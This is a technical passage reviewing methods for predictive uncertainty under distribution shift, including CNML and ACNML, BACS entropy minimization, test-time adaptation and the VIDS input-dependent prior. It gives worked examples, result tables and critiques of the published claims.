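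The study compares a Gaussian process on learned features, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs, and an ensemble of five networks. The Gaussian process uses inducing points, as DUE does, but Tangsali and colleagues treat spectral-normalized networks as a separate alternative, so the study does not directly test SNGP or DUE. It reports model uncertainty separately from a learned variance for the remaining misfit. In the table, the AUROC measures how well a car's average uncertainty separates each new body style from fastbacks, and the last two columns compare estate cars with fastbacks.

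| Uncertainty score | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estate cars | Rise in pressure error | Rise in pressure uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, model uncertainty | 0.452 | 0.684 | 23.5% | 3.8% |
| Gaussian process, total | 0.514 | 0.719 | 23.5% | 3.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.451 | 0.650 | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.562 | 0.883 | 34.6% | 10.8% |

None of the methods reliably detected the notchbacks, which were a new kind of car. The 95% intervals for all four scores contain 0.5, including 0.372 to 0.533 for the Gaussian process's model uncertainty and 0.480 to 0.641 for the ensemble. But the error in predicted pressure was only 4% to 5% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks, so even an uncertainty estimate that tracked error perfectly would hardly have risen.

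The estate cars were harder, and every method raised its uncertainty too little. The ensemble detected them best, although it contains no measure of distance. Its uncertainty rose by only 10.8%, but consistently enough for an estate car to receive a higher uncertainty than a fastback in 88% of pairs. Its error rose three times as much as its uncertainty. Recalibrating on fastbacks cannot correct this mismatch, because it multiplies the uncertainty for both kinds of car by the same factor.

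The Gaussian process was also limited by its small model uncertainty, the part that depends on distance, which had a standard deviation only about a tenth as large as the total. Since variances add, doubling that standard deviation would widen the total range by only about 1.4%. Tangsali and colleagues also warn that if the network gives unfamiliar shapes the same features as familiar ones, the Gaussian process has no basis for assigning them more uncertainty. This feature collapse could explain its result on notchbacks.

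Distance awareness worked better on the flow around aerofoils (wing cross-sections), where the new cases met the oncoming air at angles outside the training range. The Gaussian process's model uncertainty detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.773 for dropout. The network receives the angle directly as an input, which may make this shift easier to preserve in the features than a change in a car's shape. But uncertainty grew only 0.7 times as much as error. After calibration on familiar angles, the typical error at the new angles was 4.7 times the stated standard deviation, so the uncertainty ranges were far too narrow.

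In a third test, on simulated car crashes, the inputs were the thicknesses of 33 structural parts, all within the range covered in training. In two of the seven test crashes, the structure rebounded strongly, and the Gaussian process's error was 3.5 times as large as in the other five, but its uncertainty was the same in both groups. Seven crashes are a small sample, but they show the opposite problem to the notchbacks. The predictions were poor even though the inputs were familiar, so measuring distance more accurately would not have helped.

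## Test inputs as evidence: refitting for each label and adapting to the test set

The methods in the last section fix the distribution over the weights before any test input arrives. Other methods use the unlabeled test inputs as evidence. Unlabeled inputs don't change the posterior of a standard Bayesian network, so these methods have to depart from the standard model.

### What an unlabelled input can reveal

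The proof is short and dates from 2000. Seeger, in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, gives the inputs their own parameters φ, alongside the weights θ that relate inputs to labels. The standard model draws θ and φ independently from their priors, then draws each input from $p(x \mid \phi)$ and its label from $p(y \mid x, \theta)$. With training data D and a set U of unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_m$, the joint distribution is

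$$p(\theta,\phi,D,U) = \Big[p(\theta)\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)\Big]\Big[p(\phi)\prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \phi)\prod_{j} p(\tilde x_j \mid \phi)\Big].$$

The unlabelled inputs appear only in the second bracket, which does not contain θ. Integrating over φ turns that bracket into a constant, so $p(\theta \mid D, U) = p(\theta \mid D)$. This holds for any number of unlabelled inputs, and even if the input distribution is known exactly.

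Seeger's remedy is to let the prior on the weights depend on the input distribution, replacing $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid \phi)$. The posterior becomes

$$p(\theta \mid D,U) \;\propto\; \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)\int p(\theta \mid \phi)\,p(\phi \mid x_{1:n},U)\,d\phi.$$

The labels enter as before, but the integral replaces the fixed prior. Unlabelled inputs now affect θ because they show which values of φ are plausible. Slavutsky and Blei likewise make the prior depend on x* before its label is known.

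Suppose a classifier labels a case positive if x is above a threshold, and the training labels fit thresholds of 3 and 5 equally well. A new input at x* = 4 then has a 50% chance of being positive. Many unlabelled inputs then arrive, with a dense cluster around 5 and almost none near 3. If we assume that gaps usually separate the classes, $p(\theta \mid \phi)$ might give the threshold of 3 a probability of 90%. The chance that x* is positive then rises to 90% without any new labels.

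If the two classes overlap and the true threshold is 5, the same inputs make the prediction worse. Seeger warns that this harm usually grows with the amount of unlabelled data, because a rigid but wrong assumption then has more influence on the prediction. An ordinary prior that is vague but roughly right can do better. Seeger (2009), in *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, adds that such failures happen unexpectedly in practice, not only in constructed examples.

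Some assumptions of this kind are easier to defend. Seeger shows that co-training, an earlier method for classifying web pages, amounts to a prior that depends on the inputs. One classifier uses the text of a page and another uses the text of the links to it. The prior allows only pairs of classifiers that agree on every page that can occur, so each unlabelled page rules out the pairs that disagree on it.

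### Refitting for each possible label

Conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) needs no assumption about how inputs arise. For each possible label y, it adds the pair (x*, y) to the training data and refits the model:

$$\hat\theta_y = \arg\max_\theta \Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta) + \log p(y \mid x^*,\theta)\Big].$$

It then takes the probability that each refitted model gives to its own added label, and divides by the sum:

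$$p_{\text{CNML}}(y \mid x^*) = \frac{p(y \mid x^*,\hat\theta_y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x^*,\hat\theta_{y'})}.$$

Suppose there are two labels and x* is unfamiliar. Refitting with the first label gives that label a probability of 0.95, and refitting with the second gives that one 0.90. These probabilities come from different models, so they need not add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.85, gives forecast probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. When x* is familiar, the training data make it harder for refitting to raise the probability of the wrong label. If the two refits give 0.97 and 0.05, dividing by their sum, 1.02, gives 0.95 and 0.05.

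The method comes from data compression theory, and *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020) argues for using it on inputs unlike the training data. Its formal justification is that CNML minimizes the largest regret over all labels, where regret is the log-probability that the refitted model gives to the correct label minus the log-probability in the forecast. In the unfamiliar case, suppose the original network gave 90% and 10%. Its regret would be log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 if the first label is correct and log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 if the second is. CNML's regret is log 1.85 = 0.62 either way. This worst-case guarantee does not imply that forecasts of 51% come true 51% of the time.

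CNML can distinguish between the logistic regression cases in the last section, but distance could not. In the first case, 400 training inputs lie at 0.5 and −0.5, the estimated slope is 2, and the new input is x* = 5. Adding x* with label 0 lowers the slope only to about 1.75, because a smaller slope would fit the training labels badly. With this slope, label 0 has a probability of only about 0.0002, so CNML still assigns label 1 a high probability.

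In the second case, 400 training inputs lie at 5 and −5, every label matches the sign of x, and the new input is x* = 0.5. Ordinary maximum likelihood makes the slope as large as it can and gives label 1 a probability near 1. Refitting with label 0 gives a slope of about 1.73, which still fits the training data well and gives label 0 a probability of 0.30. Refitting with label 1 gives that label a probability of almost 1. Normalizing these two probabilities gives a forecast of 77% for label 1 and 23% for label 0. The true values are 73% and 27%, but the method doesn't guarantee such a close match.

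This works because the logistic model has only one adjustable number. A large network can fit almost any label at x* while still fitting the training data. Each refit then gives its assigned label a probability near 1, so with K classes the forecast is about 1/K for each, even on familiar inputs. Zhou and Levine therefore add a prior to the refitting objective, and in their two-dimensional example the forecasts become more confident as the prior gets stronger.

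That again raises the problem that the training data may not determine which prior is right. In the two-weight model, let θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ be the logit of a two-class classifier, with x₂ always 0 in training. Suppose plentiful data fix θ₁, and a new input has θ₁x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The MAP solution has θ₂ = 0 and gives the first label 88%. Without a prior, refitting θ₂ can make either label almost certain, so CNML gives each 50%. With the prior N(0, 1) on θ₂, the refits for the first and second labels give their own labels probabilities of 0.93 and 0.69, which normalize to a forecast of 57% for the first label. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, those probabilities are 0.88 and 0.13, and the forecast is 87%.

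### ACNML: a posterior in place of the training data

Refitting a neural network on all its training data for every label of every new input is far too slow. Zhou and Levine's amortized version, ACNML, summarizes the training data once in an approximate posterior q(θ), and then solves

$$\hat\theta_y = \arg\max_\theta \big[\log p(y \mid x^*,\theta) + \log q(\theta)\big].$$

With a Gaussian q, the second term penalizes the squared distance from the trained weights, most heavily in directions where q is narrow. For each label, the procedure starts at the centre of q and takes five or ten gradient steps. Zhou and Levine prove that the result approaches exact CNML as the training set grows if the training loss is smooth and convex, but the training loss of a deep network is not convex.

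For VGG16, a standard image network, ACNML took 0.37 seconds per picture, compared with 0.0013 seconds for an ordinary prediction. Direct refitting took 102 seconds for one pass through the training data, and it needs at least one pass for each label. ACNML's running time does not depend on the size of the training set, but it grows in proportion to the number of classes.

Zhou and Levine tested ACNML on rotated MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Under large rotations and severe corruption, ACNML's calibration error was much lower than that of MAP or of ordinary averaging over the same approximate posterior. All three methods had about the same accuracy. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, improved slightly on the corrupted photographs.

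On upright and slightly rotated digits, ACNML was underconfident and worse calibrated than the other methods. On clean photographs, whether it was better calibrated than ordinary averaging depended on the posterior. With a SWAG posterior, ACNML had a calibration error of 0.012, compared with 0.028 for ordinary averaging. With a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian whose width comes from the curvature of the loss at the MAP solution, ACNML's error was 0.036, compared with 0.010 for ordinary averaging.

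ACNML's improvement under shift comes partly from the inaccuracy of its approximation, not only from the CNML principle. Zhou and Levine compared ACNML with direct refitting on MNIST and found that q constrained the weights much less than the real training data did. ACNML could therefore fit wrong labels more easily, even on ordinary test digits, which made it less confident. Under severe rotation, this lower confidence made it better calibrated than direct refitting. For the SWAG posterior, they also adjusted the strength of q by hand, weakening the constraint as far as they could without hurting accuracy or likelihood on held-out data. A different strength would have changed ACNML's confidence on the corrupted images.

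Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, replace the gradient steps with a formula that uses the gradient at x* and the curvature of the training loss to estimate how much a label's probability would rise if the network were fitted to that label. In an overconfident network, the probabilities of unlikely labels are too hard to raise for this to work, so they first soften the network's probabilities with a temperature. Their method, IF-COMP, ran 7 to 15 times faster than ACNML, and it matched or beat strong alternatives on calibration under shift, detecting wrong training labels and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

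### BACS: assuming that test inputs have clear labels

A year after ACNML, Zhou and Levine (2021) extended Seeger's idea to shifted inputs in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*. In their model, the training inputs come from a distribution with parameters φ and the test inputs from another with parameters $\tilde\phi$. The same weights θ produce the labels for both, as covariate shift requires. The prior on θ depends on both φ and $\tilde\phi$, so test inputs carry information about the weights.

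The link between them is an assumption that test inputs have unambiguous labels. If a classifier separates cars from bicycles, people will mostly give it pictures that clearly show one or the other. Zhou and Levine express this through the entropy of a prediction,

$$H(Y \mid x,\theta) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x,\theta)\log p(y \mid x,\theta).$$

With two classes, this is 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.06 for 99%. Their prior favours weights with low average entropy on the test inputs. Writing $p_0(\theta)$ for the part of the prior that does not depend on the inputs, the log posterior is, up to a constant,

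$$\log p_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta) - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(Y \mid \tilde x_j,\theta).$$

Suppose two settings of the weights are equally probable given the training data, but one is 90% confident on every test input and the other is 60% confident. Their average entropies are 0.33 and 0.67. With α = 10, the more confident setting becomes about 32 times as probable as the other.

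A setting that gives 90% to the opposite labels has the same entropy, so this term cannot show which labels are correct. Any single network that minimizes it will tend to be overconfident. Zhou and Levine therefore average over several networks. Disagreement between the networks can still indicate uncertainty when each one is confident.

The practical method, BACS (Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift), trains ten networks from different starting weights and fits a Gaussian posterior around each. Like ACNML, it then uses the Gaussians in place of the training data. When test inputs arrive, BACS adjusts each network to lower the entropy of its predictions while keeping the weights probable under its own Gaussian, and then averages the ten networks' predictions. It also uses batches of test inputs to recompute the averages and variances in the networks' normalization layers, which rescale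 internal features.

The main comparison was with TENT (Wang et al., 2020), which minimizes entropy with a single network. TENT changes only the scale and shift of the normalization layers, and its objective has no term for the training data. The table shows accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) on corrupted photographs. The CIFAR-10 figures are for the most severe corruption. The figures for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, are averages over all levels of corruption.

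| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ECE | NLL | ImageNet: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 59.9% | 0.249 | 1.89 | 41.8% | 0.064 | 3.13 |
| One network, normalization adapted | 82.4% | 0.120 | 0.86 | 51.5% | 0.171 | 2.68 |
| TENT | 84.3% | 0.112 | 0.79 | 57.1% | 0.034 | 2.04 |
| Ensemble | 61.7% | 0.168 | 1.54 | 46.0% | 0.073 | 2.79 |
| Ensemble, normalization adapted | 86.0% | 0.032 | 0.47 | 58.3% | 0.259 | 2.43 |
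| Ensemble of TENT networks | 87.3% | 0.029 | 0.44 | 62.4% | 0.101 | 1.79 |
| BACS | 87.8% | 0.030 | 0.43 | 63.0% | 0.083 | 1.73 |

BACS has the best accuracy and likelihood on both collections, but on CIFAR-10 most of the gain comes from using an ensemble and adapting its normalization. These two steps alone reach 86.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.032, without assuming clear labels. Minimizing entropy adds less than two points of accuracy and hardly changes calibration.

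On ImageNet, minimizing entropy improves calibration, though perhaps not because the assumption is right. Combining the normalization-adapted networks into an ensemble raised the calibration error from 0.171 to 0.259. Averaging predictions cannot raise average confidence, and accuracy went up, so the ensemble must have been underconfident. Minimizing entropy then helped because it made the predictions more confident. The same step worsens calibration when a network is already overconfident. On CIFAR-100, running five passes of TENT over the corrupted images instead of one raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.5%, but also raised the calibration error from 0.228 to 0.259.

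The Gaussian term prevents some failures and causes others. Without it, adapting the whole network brought accuracy close to zero on many ImageNet corruptions. Even with it, BACS classified almost no images correctly under the most severe contrast change. The term was too restrictive when Zhou and Levine adapted a network from photographs of house numbers to MNIST digits. After ten passes, BACS was 86.3% accurate, compared with 93.0% without the term. On clean CIFAR-100 images, BACS was slightly worse calibrated than an unadapted ensemble (0.051 versus 0.043).

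BACS also needs many test inputs from the same shifted distribution, whereas CNML can work with a single new input. For the results in the table, BACS adapted to the whole test set before making any predictions. When it predicted each batch as it arrived, its calibration error on ImageNet rose from 0.083 to 0.150, with accuracy at 61.8%.

### Calibration while a network adapts

Recent studies confirm that minimizing entropy can make a network overconfident. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked calibration error while TENT adapted a network to CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise. The error rose steadily to about three times its initial value, even though the kind of noise stayed the same.

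Adapting the network to the test set can still improve calibration. *MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapting a network to corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs with TENT left average confidence at 75% but raised accuracy from 54% to 68%, so the calibration error fell from 0.211 to 0.069. With another network on corrupted ImageNet photographs, doubling the entropy loss raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.6% but also raised the calibration error from 0.064 to 0.073.

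The two groups try to fix the overconfidence in different ways. Nam and colleagues keep the adapted network's predicted label but replace its confidence. They randomly alter the average and spread of an image's early features, which mostly reflect its visual style, and base the new confidence on how many of 20 altered versions keep the same label. They lower this confidence if the label also stays the same when the content is changed. On CIFAR-100 photographs whose corruption changed over time, the average calibration error was 5.5%, compared with 44.4% for a temperature learned on clean images. A fixed temperature fails here because both the inputs and the network keep changing.

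MIRA changes the adaptation itself by giving less weight to inputs with unstable predictions when the network minimizes entropy. To find these inputs, it adds random noise to the weights of the last layer and measures how much the predictions for each input vary. Like CNML, it tests how easily a change in the weights could change the answer, but it uses random changes instead of fitting each label.

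Adding MIRA to TENT on the CIFAR-100 photographs lowered the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.045 and raised accuracy by about one point. Training only to reduce the variation between noisy predictions gave the lowest calibration error in the ImageNet experiment, 0.037, but accuracy fell to 29.8%. MIRA also cannot fix a network that is badly wrong. With CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, it lowered the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs only from 0.48 to 0.41, and accuracy was 35%.

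### Inputs that could have either label

CNML and BACS treat an ambiguous input in nearly opposite ways. For the unfamiliar input, one setting of the weights gives the first label 95% and another gives the second label 90%. A third setting might fit the training data just as well and give the first label 60%. CNML uses the two confident settings to show that the training data allow either label, and it forecasts 51% for the first.

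BACS penalizes the third setting most because it is the least confident. If all ten networks end at the first setting, BACS gives the first label 95%. If they split evenly between the two confident settings, it gives that label 52.5%. Its uncertainty therefore depends on the networks disagreeing, and adaptation may not preserve that disagreement. If all ten initially give the same label a slightly higher probability, minimizing entropy raises that probability further.

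The assumption behind BACS is wrong when the outcome is noisy. In the logistic example with training inputs at 5 and −5, the forecast at 0.5 has an entropy of 0.58 with a slope of 2 and 0.37 with a slope of 4. The true slope is 2, but BACS would favour 4 and become overconfident where the labels are uncertain. The same problem arises with a drug compound close to the cut-off between active and inactive, or a satellite image in which cloud hides the ground.

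CNML fails when the ease of fitting a label is a poor guide to whether the label is plausible. It is too cautious when a flexible network classifies a blurred photograph correctly but could also be refitted to give it any other label. It can be too confident when the model is rigid. For example, if the true relationship between x and the label reversed somewhere between 0.5 and 5, refitting the logistic model would still give label 1 almost 100% at x* = 5, because no slope that fits the training data allows label 0 there.

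Neither method helps if $p(y \mid x)$ has changed while the inputs look the same. A cough, for example, suggested a coronavirus infection only during the pandemic. The many older recordings would make the new label hard to fit, so CNML would stay confident in the old label. Minimizing entropy could make the network even more certain of that label.

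## VIDS: a prior that depends on the new input

CNML adds a new input to the training data with one possible label at a time and refits the model for each label. VIDS (Variational Inference under Distribution Shifts), Slavutsky and Blei's method, in effect adds the input with every possible label at once, as part of the prior. Unlike BACS, VIDS can do this for a single new input.

The change to the standard model is small. The fixed prior $p(\theta)$ becomes $p(\theta \mid x_{1:n}, x^*)$, which its authors call an adaptive prior, and the prediction becomes

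$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D, x^*)\,d\theta, \qquad p(\theta \mid D, x^*) \;\propto\; p(\theta \mid x_{1:n}, x^*)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

VIDS uses the training labels as before, but the distribution over the weights now depends on the new input x*, as the likelihood of its outcome already did. Seeger's prior also depended on the inputs, but through φ, the inferred parameters of an input distribution. VIDS omits φ and makes the prior a direct function of the inputs.

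### Why beliefs about weights might depend on inputs

In a workshop summary of the work, Slavutsky and Blei object that Bayesian neural networks treat the inputs as fixed and place all the uncertainty in the weights. Distance-aware methods do the same, and they rely on a distance measure chosen in advance, which may not reflect how much a shift harms the predictions. Slavutsky and Blei also point out that people usually choose a network's architecture arbitrarily, so it may not match the process that generates the data. Someone who expects a shift, for example to images from another hospital, therefore has reason to revise their prior beliefs about the weights.

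A simple example supports this last argument. Suppose the outcome is exactly x² and the model is a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error has a slope of 1 when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, although $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both cases. If θ means the best slope for the inputs at hand, the location of the new inputs is evidence about θ.

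But if the best slope differs between the two populations, labels from the first are weaker evidence about the second. VIDS still multiplies in the likelihood of the training labels as if the same θ applied to both populations. The argument also does not determine what form the dependence on x* should take.

Slavutsky and Blei illustrate the idea with a two-class model whose logit is

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2,$$

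where x₂ equals 1/2 in every training case but varies among new cases. The training data can then determine β₀ + β₂/2 but not β₀ and β₂ separately. (The paper gives the undetermined combinations as those with the same β₀ + β₂, which would be right if x₂ were fixed at 1.)

For instance, take β₁ = 0 and three settings of (β₀, β₂): (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, −2). All three give a logit of 1, or a probability of 73%, for every training case. For a new case with x₂ = 2.5, they give logits of 5, 1 and −3, or probabilities of 99%, 73% and 5%. How the sum divides between β₀ and β₂ affects the prediction for this new case, although it did not affect the predictions for the training cases.

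The example is a good argument for caution about such inputs, but a fixed prior can also provide it. The earlier one-weight model is a counterexample to Slavutsky and Blei's claim that x* does not affect a standard model's predictive uncertainty. *VIDS-Seg* (Fischer and Özkan Elsen, 2026), which extends the method to medical images, repeats the claim, stating that the standard formulation "cannot raise uncertainty" when x* is far from the training data.

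In the logistic example, with independent N(0, 1) priors on β₀ and β₂ and plentiful data, the variance of the logit is 3.2 higher at x₂ = 2.5 than at x₂ = 1/2. As in the two-weight model, the size of the increase depends on a prior width that cannot be checked against the training data. An input-conditioned prior could be useful if it gave a better width.

### The energy function

VIDS defines its prior by a formula that contains no training labels:

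$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:n}, x^*) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \log p(y \mid x_i, \theta)\,dy + \int \log p(y \mid x^*, \theta)\,dy\right).$$

The expression in the exponent is the energy function. Here y ranges over all possible outcomes, not just the observed one. For a classifier, the integrals become sums over the classes.

With two classes, each input contributes

$$\log p(y=0 \mid x, \theta) + \log p(y=1 \mid x, \theta).$$

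This is the log-likelihood of two observations at x, one with each label. If the network's logit at x is 0, both probabilities are 50% and the sum is −1.39. If the logit is 3, the probabilities are 95% and 5% and the sum is −3.10. The difference is 1.71, so this one input makes weights that produce a logit of 0 about 5.5 ($e^{1.71}$) times as probable as weights that produce a logit of 3. A logit of −3 gives the same penalty as a logit of 3.

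The penalty grows quickly with the number of classes. Suppose there are ten, and one setting gives each of them 10% while another gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. The sums are −23.0 and −41.5, so a single input favours the undecided setting by about 100 million to 1. For K classes with probabilities $p_k$, and with u for the forecast that gives each class 1/K,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k = -K\log K - K\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p).$$

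The first term is a constant. The second penalizes any departure from equal probabilities for all classes, weighted by the number of classes. VIDS applies this penalty to x* and every training input, whereas noise contrastive priors apply a similar one to invented inputs.

Under Bayes' rule, the x* term can also be read as a replacement for the factor $p(x^* \mid \theta, D)$, which cancels in a standard network. VIDS in effect uses $p(y=0 \mid x^*, \theta)\,p(y=1 \mid x^*, \theta)$ instead, which treats inputs near the decision boundary as more likely to occur than clear cases. BACS assumes the opposite. The VIDS assumption might suit a clinic that receives only patients whom other doctors could not diagnose, but it does not follow from covariate shift.

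### Whether the new input widens the uncertainty

According to the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, the prior "naturally increases uncertainty" for inputs far from the training distribution, where predictions are likely to get worse. Fischer and Özkan Elsen describe a more specific mechanism, in which the posterior over the weights widens whenever x* is novel, and the predictive uncertainty widens with it.

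The energy function contains no measure of novelty. Its x* term is the same function of the network's prediction at x* whether the input is familiar or strange. Any difference between familiar and strange inputs must therefore come from how much freedom the training data leave the network in its prediction at x*.

In the logistic example, the three settings are equally probable under the terms for the training inputs, because they make identical predictions there. At x₂ = 2.5, they predict 99%, 73% and 5%, and the x* term multiplies their probabilities by 0.007, 0.197 and 0.045 respectively. After rescaling, their probabilities are 3%, 79% and 18%. The variance of β₂ falls from 2.67 to 0.74, and the standard deviation of the three predictions falls from 0.40 to 0.27. The average prediction rises only from 59% to 61%.

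Here the new input narrows the distribution over the weights. Slavutsky and Blei describe the same behaviour in their appendix, where the prior concentrates around particular combinations of β₀ and β₂ as new inputs with varying x₂ arrive. The unlabelled inputs affect the weights as labelled data would. If β₂ is the only weight that affects the logit, a hundred new inputs with an x₂ variance of 1 give β₂ a mean of zero and a variance of about 0.02. The model is then nearly certain that the new feature has no effect, although it has no labelled evidence for this.

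The x* term can also raise uncertainty as intended. Suppose that after training, a setting that predicts 99% for x* has a probability of 90%, and a setting that predicts 50% has a probability of 10%. The x* term favours the second setting by about 25 to 1, which changes these probabilities to 26% and 74%. The average prediction falls from 94% to 63%, and the standard deviation of the predictions rises from 0.15 to 0.22.

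If x* were familiar, many training labels would already have lowered the probability of the undecided setting, say to 1 in 10,000. The x* term would raise this only to about 1 in 400, and the average prediction would stay at 99%. The method would then be cautious about the strange input and confident about the familiar one, without measuring their distance from the training data.

Whether total uncertainty rises therefore depends on which predictions remain plausible. If they all favour the same class, the x* term always moves their average towards 50%, because it gives more weight to the less confident ones. If they favour different classes, the average is already uncertain, and the term may mainly remove disagreement.

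The printed formula also reacts too strongly to small changes in a feature that never varied. Suppose the training data fix β₁ and β₀ + β₂/2, and a familiar input has a logit of 2, which is a predicted probability of 88%. Nothing in the formula restricts β₂ until a new input differs in x₂. If one differs even slightly, the x* term alone determines the distribution of its logit. Its predicted probability is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 50%.

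That may be reasonable at x₂ = 2.5. But the formula gives the same answer at x₂ = 0.501, where the input is almost identical to the training cases, because the unrestricted β₂ can be large enough to offset any change, however small. Multiplying the formula by an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights would remove this jump, but would also bring back a prior width that cannot be checked against the training data.

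### Numerical outcomes

For a numerical outcome, the integral in the energy function needs finite limits. Fischer and Özkan Elsen describe it as a Monte Carlo integral over the real line, meaning an estimate from random draws of y. But if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance σ², log p(y | x, θ) falls without bound as y moves away from the prediction, so the integral over the whole line is minus infinity for every setting of the weights.

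A finite range from a to b, with midpoint m, gives a usable result. With f(x*) for the network's prediction,

$$\int_a^b \log p(y \mid x^*, \theta)\,dy = \text{constant} - \frac{b-a}{2\sigma^2}\big(f(x^*)-m\big)^2.$$

This pulls the prediction towards the middle of the range. It has the same effect as adding b − a observations at x*, all with the outcome m. The number of observations depends on the unit of measurement, so recording children's heights in centimetres instead of metres would make the pull 100 times as strong relative to the data. Averaging over the range instead of integrating avoids this problem and is equivalent to adding one observation.

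In the one-weight model with its fixed N(0, 1) prior, the prediction at x* = 10 has a mean of 20 and a variance of 4 from the uncertain slope. Averaging over a range centred on zero, with a noise variance of 1, adds a precision of 1. The variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{1/4 + 1} = 0.8,$$

and the mean falls to 4. With the noise included, the standard deviation falls from 2.2 to 1.3. The x* term has moved the prediction a long way and also made the model more certain of it.

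In a linear model with any number of weights, a Gaussian prior and a known noise variance, an extra observation cannot raise the variance of a prediction, whatever value is observed. The same is true of an imaginary observation at x*.

The full VIDS prior drops the N(0, 1) prior and adds one such term for each of the 24 training inputs. The table compares the two priors, with averages still taken over a range centred on zero. The variances come from the uncertain slope and exclude the noise.

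| New input x* | Fixed prior: mean | Fixed prior: variance | VIDS prior: mean | VIDS prior: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Uncertainty rises with distance under both priors, but much less under VIDS, where the variance never exceeds 1. The mean also returns to the middle of the range, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data.

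Which prior does better depends on the true relation outside the training data. If the outcome at x* = 10 is about 20, the VIDS prediction misses by about 13 standard deviations. If the relation levels off and the outcome is 2, as it is at x* = 1, the VIDS prediction misses by about one standard deviation and the fixed-prior prediction by eight. The training data cannot show which of these cases holds.

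The result changes if the network also estimates the noise variance for each input. The integral is then largest when f(x*) is at the midpoint and the noise variance is (b − a)²/12. For a range from −5 to 5, this gives a standard deviation of 2.9. The network can therefore satisfy the x* term by predicting more noise, which widens its predicted range. But this increases the noise part of the uncertainty, while the argument for VIDS is about uncertainty in the weights.

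### The same treatment for training inputs

The energy function gives every training input the same imaginary labels as x*. Suppose a two-class model is so flexible that it can choose the probability p of the observed label separately for each training case. The observed label contributes log p, and the imaginary pair contributes log p + log(1 − p). The total,

$$2\log p + \log(1-p),$$

is highest at p = 2/3. With ten classes, the observed label would get only 2/11, or 18%.

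More data does not correct this. If an input occurs a thousand times in training with the same label every time, it also adds a thousand imaginary pairs, and p is still 2/3. An ordinary prior has less influence as data accumulates, but this prior's influence grows with the data. The same effect halves the slope in the one-weight model, so the VIDS mean at x* = 1 is about 1 instead of 2.

These figures apply when the divergence from the prior has its full weight in the training objective. The published experiments use one hundredth of that weight or less. At one hundredth, the flexible model assigns the observed label a probability of 99%.

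The new input adds only one term to these n terms, and its influence depends on how different it is from the training inputs. In the one-weight model, a new input at x* = 1 raises the slope's precision from 48 to 49, which hardly matters, while one at x* = 10 raises it to 148. With 5,000 training inputs instead of 24, the new input at x* = 10 would raise the precision only from 10,000 to 10,100. So with a large training set, the prior can be almost the same for every new input except those that differ in a direction the training inputs barely cover.

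Fischer and Özkan Elsen thank Slavutsky for code and advice, and they print the energy function in the same form, with the same imaginary outcomes at training and test inputs. They do not discuss the narrowing at x* or the pull on the training labels. An implementation could avoid some of these problems by departing from the printed formula, for instance by choosing a particular range for y or scaling the terms.

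### Older priors built from imaginary data

Statisticians have long expressed prior beliefs as imaginary observations. Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, so after s successes in n trials it estimates the probability of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After one success in one trial, the estimate is 2/3, the same value that the flexible model gives an observed label. But Laplace's rule adds this pair only once for the whole series, so after a thousand successes in a thousand trials its estimate is 99.9%.

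Later methods apply the idea to models with covariates. Clogg and colleagues (1991) stabilized logistic regressions on census data by adding a few imaginary cases, with labels in the same proportions as in the real data. Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson (1996) turned an expert's expectations at a few chosen inputs into imaginary cases. Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced catalytic priors, which use a simpler model fitted to the same data to generate the imaginary outcomes. The user chooses how many real cases the imaginary data should count as in total.

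In all three methods, the imaginary labels represent something the user believes or has estimated, and their total weight can stay small as the real data grow. VIDS gives every class the same number of imaginary labels, even if one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, the x* term still pulls the prediction for an unfamiliar patient towards 50%. A version that used the class shares in the training data would pull it towards 1%.

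In linear regression, the connection to an older prior is exact. When one averages over the range of y and centres it on zero, the VIDS prior has mean zero and covariance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top + x^* x^{*\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

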